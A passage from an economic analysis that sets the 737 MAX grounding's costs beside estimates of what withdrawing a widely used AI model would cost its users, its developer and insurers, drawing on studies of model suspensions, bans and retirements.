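| Those during the 20 months, at the risk implied by the December 2018 analysis | About 13 | $1.6 billion |

The two lower rows are based on the assumptions that the fleet stays at 387 aircraft and that each crash kills 190 people. By this measure, the grounding fails the test on either estimate of the risk. It would have had to prevent about ten crashes to pass.

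That does not make the grounding a mistake. The comparison leaves out the damage a third crash would have done to public trust in the aircraft, and perhaps in air travel generally. It also includes costs the FAA could not have avoided, because other regulators had already grounded the MAX and Boeing would have faced much of the bill anyway. The grounding lasted 20 months, but nobody was choosing that length in March 2019. Boeing expected a much shorter grounding, which would have cost far less per death avoided.

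### Why waiting is tempting

The manufacturer and the airlines pay for a grounding immediately, while delaying one might or might not cause harm. Passengers would suffer the worst of that harm, and most of them don't know the risk they are accepting.

Let C be the cost of stopping now, p the chance of another accident before the repair arrives, D the harm from that accident, and G the cost of the grounding that would follow it. Stopping now is cheaper on average if

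p × (D + G) > C

In December 2018 the FAA expected a repair within seven months. At $80,000 per aircraft per day, grounding the fleet for that long would have cost airlines about $6.7 billion. A crash killing 190 people does about $2.1 billion of harm by the official value of a statistical life, and the grounding that eventually happened cost $21.3 billion. Grounding the fleet in December would therefore have been cheaper than waiting if the chance of another crash was above about 29 percent.

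The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly, which implies a chance of about 2.5 percent, so waiting looked much cheaper. If ten in 100 would fail, the chance is about 22 percent and the decision is close. If half would fail, the chance is about 70 percent and stopping is clearly better. Anyone who would have to pay for a grounding had a strong financial reason to prefer the FAA's assumption, whether or not that reason influenced them.

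Nearly all of the cost of waiting comes from G, which nobody foresaw. A company that expects a later grounding to cost no more than an immediate one has no financial reason to stop early unless it also counts the harm to passengers. Boeing was still badly underestimating its costs in late 2019, even though it had far more information than a year earlier.

The delay also meant that more aircraft were grounded. The fleet grew by about 60 percent between the two crashes, and Boeing kept building MAXs for nine months after the grounding began. It had to store the aircraft it could not deliver, and each late delivery could add to a customer's claim. If the MAX had been grounded earlier, the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight would not have died. The grounding might still have lasted 20 months, in which case acting earlier would have saved less money.

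Compensation changes airlines' incentives. An airline that expects the manufacturer to cover its losses has less reason to resist a grounding, although it may wait years for the money and recover only part. At the end of 2020, Boeing still owed its customers about $5.5 billion for the MAX grounding. It expected to settle $2.3 billion of this by reducing what customers paid on delivery of aircraft, and only $0.6 billion in cash. Most of the rest was still under negotiation. An airline that accepts discounts on future MAXs gets their full value only if the MAX returns to service and the airline keeps buying it.

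## What would it cost to pull a widely used AI model?

Airlines cancel flights when a regulator grounds an airliner because they have few spare aircraft, but most users of an AI model can switch to another within minutes if its developer withdraws it. Their loss depends on how much worse the second model is at their work, and some users won't have a second model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

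The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 took a leading model away from everybody on a date none of its users had chosen. Hua (2026) used it as a natural experiment on programmers who share their code on the website GitHub, in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. A programmer who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and someone with permission merges the change into the project or rejects it. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to the request naming the model that helped, so Hua could see who had been using Fable.

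The study compared 297 developers who used Fable in its first three days with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Its method, difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected both groups. Suppose Fable's users had 93 percent of their requests merged before losing the model and 90 percent afterward, while the other group went from 92 to 91 percent over the same days. The other group's one-point fall had nothing to do with losing Fable, so losing Fable explains only two points of the three-point fall among its users. Hua also allowed for each developer's usual merge rate and averaged the results within the periods before and after the suspension.

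Access to Fable raised the share of requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. Developers with access used Fable for only part of their work, so Hua also estimated the effect per request that used it, which was 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

Most of the work moved to the next model down, Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower than Fable on a standard coding benchmark. Among the requests that credited Claude, 82 percent named Fable while it was available. During the suspension, under 1 percent named Fable and 75 percent named Opus 4.8.

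This does not prove that the suspension did no harm. Developers in the Fable group were already getting about 93 percent of their requests merged before Fable's release, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 requests, developers had merged 95 percent themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore shows mainly that the developer considered the job finished, and the record would look the same if Opus had needed three attempts and an extra hour.

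Hua also checked some outcomes that had more room to change. The share merged within an hour did not change, though the range was wide (−5.8 to +5.8 points). Fable's users opened 5.0 requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 after the model came back. As a check on the method, comparing two periods when nobody had Fable produced a difference of −2.6 points, which was not statistically significant but was larger than the main result. This design probably can't detect an effect of one or two points.

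Fable had also been public for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a business process around it. The fallback came from the same company and worked in the same tools. Five ordinary upgrades between Claude models in 2026 gave a similar result, with the merge rate changing by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Hua attributes this to developers mostly handing over tasks the older model could already do. That explanation would not apply to the cyber-defenders who lost Mythos 5, since they had wanted it for the hardest tasks.

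### Losing a whole service

Italy's 2023 privacy order against ChatGPT removed the whole service, not just one version. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released within three weeks of the order, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered.

That figure describes only the fall in the chance that a developer affiliated with an organisation would publish a release (a packaged version of some software) on a given day. The chance was about 2.4 percent on average, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The same developers' total activity did not change significantly, and developers without an affiliation showed no clear effect on any measure.

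*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) revises and replaces the first paper, and reaches a different conclusion. It covers over 36,000 users instead of about 8,000, four working days on each side of the ban, and broader measures of output. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output. Less experienced users, defined as those who opened accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. But some routine work suffered, as Italian users were about a third less likely to close an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day.

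A ban can raise output if the tool wastes its users' time. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and beginners would have had the most trouble noticing the errors. Models have improved much since then, so a ban in 2026 would be less likely to help anyone. The Italian ban was easy to get around. Searches for software that hides a user's location jumped, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working.

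Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, studied something closer to a loss of all models at once. They asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them university students, to work for four days without any language model. Participants underestimated how long tasks would take. Some accepted lower quality, and one English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". However, several felt the work was more their own, and some found asking people more useful than asking a model.

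The average loss can't be estimated from ten volunteers chosen for their dependence on the technology. But their diaries describe losses that a count of finished work would miss, such as overtime and lower standards. Volunteers also postponed tasks until the four days were over. A short withdrawal may do less harm per day than a long one, because people can catch up on some of the work afterwards.

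Outages are another possible source of evidence. Oh and colleagues mention the Cloudflare failure of November 2025, which interrupted ChatGPT and other services, and the later news reports about how much workers relied on ChatGPT. Such reports do not measure lost work, and many people just wait when an outage lasts a few hours. The failure does point to a risk for anyone planning a fallback, because Cloudflare carries internet traffic for many companies and a rival model behind the same network could become unreachable at the same time.

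### What users miss besides output

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on 61,846 protest posts with the hashtag #keep4o, collected between August 2025 and March 2026. About 22,900 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and some gave two.

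The most common reason was trust or a continuing relationship with the model, which appeared in 37 percent of those posts. The model's conversational style appeared in 31 percent, and the lack of an equivalent alternative in 28 percent. Personalised help with work, study or other everyday tasks appeared in only 11 percent. These users had a newer model that OpenAI considered better, but many still felt it did not replace something they had lost.

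The posts came from 6,270 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so fewer than one user in 10,000 took part. Many others may have been unhappy without posting, but a protest hashtag can't show how many were indifferent or preferred the new model. GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, formally classified the posts, so the percentages depend partly on how it labeled them.

The notice period probably mattered too. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time in August to move their work to another model. A safety withdrawal may allow no notice, so it would tend to disrupt users more than a planned retirement of the same model.

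### What the order did to Anthropic's prospects

Anthropic was preparing to go public when the government suspended Fable. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the forecasting company's estimates from before the suspension, shortly after it began and after the government lifted it.

| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension | After the order ended |
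|---|---|---|---|
| Market value 90 days after the share sale, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| The same, low end of the 80 percent range | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Date of the share sale, median | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| The same, late end of the 80 percent range | May 2027 | April 2028 | During 2027 |

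The median value rose for an unrelated reason, the high price investors had paid for SpaceX. The order mainly made bad outcomes worse. FutureSearch expected most of Anthropic's business to continue because its coding product ran largely on models the order did not cover. It thought some of the damage would outlast the order, since investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product.

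These are one forecaster's opinions, but later events fit them fairly well. In its share prospectus of 17 November, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total, and it priced them the next day. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that similar restrictions could return and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

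The accounts show no obvious loss of revenue from the suspension, though growth this fast could hide one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, when the suspension began, to $17 billion in the third. Growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, but the suspension covered only one day of the third quarter.

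A developer's lost revenue should not simply be added to its users' losses. Fable's list price was $50 per million output tokens (fragments of text), and Opus's was $25. A customer who moved the same work to Opus paid Anthropic half as much for the output, so the revenue Anthropic lost was money the customer saved.

### Many customers, one model

Insurance works badly when all the customers lose the same system at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million because its AI model becomes unavailable. The insurer pays an average of $10 million a year. If the companies use unrelated models, it will pay more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. If they all use one model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

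Real customers are closer to the second situation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. It advises insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of a model provider, because such losses are currently uninsurable. The group behind it, which includes AI researchers and people from insurance companies, wants insurers to gather enough shared data to cover AI agents properly by 2030. Until then, a company that loses its model may have to bear most of the cost itself, unless an older policy covers AI losses without mentioning them.

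### A rough estimate

The cost of a withdrawal to users has three parts: what they lose on work that moves to a fallback, what they spend on switching, and the value of work that has no fallback. Let D be the number of days, V the daily value of the model to its users, n the share of that value with no fallback, u the share of the rest that the fallback fails to recover, and S the cost of switching over and back. The total is

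D × V × (1 − n) × u + S + D × V × n

Revenue gives a starting point for V. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or $184 million a day. Customers presumably get more value than they pay for, and people on free plans pay nothing. If 500 million people would each pay $10 a month to keep a free chatbot, their access would be worth another $164 million a day. No published figure establishes how large this extra value is for the leading models, so the estimate uses $1, $3 and $10 of value per dollar of revenue.

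The total grows across three cases. In the first, Anthropic withdraws one version that brings in half its revenue. In the second, it withdraws all its models. In the third, all the leading models stop. The third case assumes that Anthropic is one of three dominant providers and that the other two each sell as much as it does, which is only a guess.

Hua's study suggests a value for u when one version is pulled. The merge rate was about 93 percent, so a drop of 2.7 points is a loss of roughly 3 percent, and a drop of 8 points, the top of the range, is a loss of about 9 percent. These figures could well be too low, because programmers with a close fallback may lose less than other users and the merge rate doesn't measure the extra time the work takes.

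If all of one provider's models stop, its rivals also need enough computing power to take on the work. In the earlier example, rivals had room for less than 40 percent of the stopped developer's requests. Extra capacity is expensive at short notice. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, at prices well above its long-term contract rates. Rivals might eventually rent the stopped provider's idle chips, but probably not within a day.

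Switching costs are mostly staff time. A company has to find every tool and agent that uses the model, rewrite instructions tailored to it, and test the replacement. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients that they might need controls wherever their internal tools send requests to a restricted model. Finding those places takes similar work. Anthropic says it has more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year. The estimate assumes that each of these customers would spend $2,000, $10,000 or $50,000 to change versions, and ten times as much to change providers. It leaves out smaller customers, although Anthropic reportedly has over 300,000 business customers in total.

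The table gives a low, middle and high value for each uncertain input. These values are assumptions, except for the revenue and the one-version figures for u.

| | One version | All of one provider's models | All leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue affected | $92 million | $184 million | $553 million |
| Value per dollar of revenue | $1 / $3 / $10 | $1 / $3 / $10 | $1 / $3 / $10 |
| Share of value with no fallback (n) | 0 / 1 / 5% | 5 / 20 / 60% | 20 / 50 / 80% |
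| Loss on work that moves (u) | 1 / 3 / 9% | 3 / 10 / 20% | 20 / 40 / 60% |
| Switching cost, in billions | $0.02 / $0.12 / $0.6 | $0.2 / $1.2 / $6 | $0.7 / $3.6 / $18 |
| Cost of 19 days, in billions | $0.04 / $0.3 / $3 | $0.5 / $4 / $30 | $4.5 / $26 / $115 |

In the middle case for one version, users would normally get $5.3 billion of value from the model over 19 days. They would lose about 4 percent of that, or $0.21 billion, and spend $0.12 billion on switching. The actual Fable suspension probably cost less, because a model that had been out for three days was unlikely to account for half of Anthropic's business.

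Losing all the leading models would cost about 80 times as much as losing one version, although it would affect only six times as much revenue. People would fall back on smaller downloadable models, older software and colleagues. The middle estimate of $26 billion is slightly more than the 737 MAX grounding cost Boeing, and users would lose it in under three weeks rather than 20 months.

A single decision in Washington could bring about this third case for a European company, though it may seem unlikely to an American one. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken this possibility seriously before June and that there was no ready alternative (Birchall, 2026, *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*).

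The formula also assumes that losses simply add up. It leaves out accidents caused by stopping an agent halfway through a task, and the damage to companies that depend on other companies' AI. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew their cover. A long halt of all the leading models might have similar knock-on effects.

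### Which input matters most

The middle estimate for one provider is $4.1 billion. Changing one input at a time gives these results.

| Input | Range | Cost, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stop | 1 to 90 days | $1.3 to $15.1 |
| Value per dollar of revenue | $1 to $10 | $2.2 to $11.0 |
| Switching cost per large customer | $20,000 to $500,000 | $3.2 to $8.9 |
| Share of value with no fallback | 5 to 60% | $2.7 to $7.9 |
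| Loss on work that moves | 3 to 20% | $3.5 to $5.0 |

Over these ranges, the length of the withdrawal matters most, and it is also what officials and developers can do most about. The 90-day figure is probably too high, since people would find better substitutes over time. The one-day figure is based on customers switching at once, when many would just wait.

The difference in cost between the three cases depends mainly on whether users can move their work elsewhere. In the middle estimates, users lose 4 percent of the model's value when one version stops, 28 percent when one provider stops and 70 percent when all the leading models do. Of the other inputs, the model's value to its users affects the cost most, but a higher value raises the cost in all three cases, so it doesn't explain why they differ so much.

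Of the factors in the table, the quality of the fallback, which Hua's study measured, matters least. A company preparing for a withdrawal may therefore benefit more from reserving some capacity on a second provider's model than from looking for the best possible replacement. Cutting the share of value with no fallback from 20 percent to 5 percent would save about $1.4 billion over 19 days, before the cost of reserving the capacity. The reserved capacity helps only if the second model does not have the same flaw.

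### What it would cost to leave the model running

The next table uses the middle cost estimates to show how much harm a stop would have to prevent to break even. It could do so either by preventing deaths, valued at $10.9 million each as in the earlier aviation estimates, or by reducing the chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage.

| What stops for 19 days | Deaths it would have to prevent | Or reduction in the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe |
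|---|---|---|
| One version | About 30 | 0.3 percentage points |
| All of one provider's models | About 380 | 4 percentage points |
| All leading models | About 2,350 | 26 percentage points |

A fairly small chance of disaster would justify stopping one version, because doing so is cheap. Only very strong evidence of danger would justify stopping every leading model, unless the potential catastrophe would cost far more than $100 billion.

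Nobody has a comparable figure for the expected harm from leaving a flawed model in use. The FAA could at least attempt such an estimate for the 737 MAX. Its assumption about pilots was badly wrong, but other people could see it and challenge it.

For an AI model, even the number of failures is usually unknown, because so many go unreported. The harm from each failure ranges from a wasted minute to a death. An analyst also has to subtract the mistakes people would make with the fallback, or with no AI at all, to count only the harm that a withdrawal would prevent. Past losses are also a poor guide. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, so last year's accidents involved less capable systems.

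At the middle cost estimate for one version, stopping Fable was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $100 billion attack by at least a third of a percentage point. The public evidence about the bypass can't show whether the risk fell by such a small amount.

It is unclear whether some effects of withdrawing GPT-4o were harms or benefits. OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But some of the protesters were mourning a relationship with GPT-4o, and they may have valued some of the reliance that OpenAI considered harmful.
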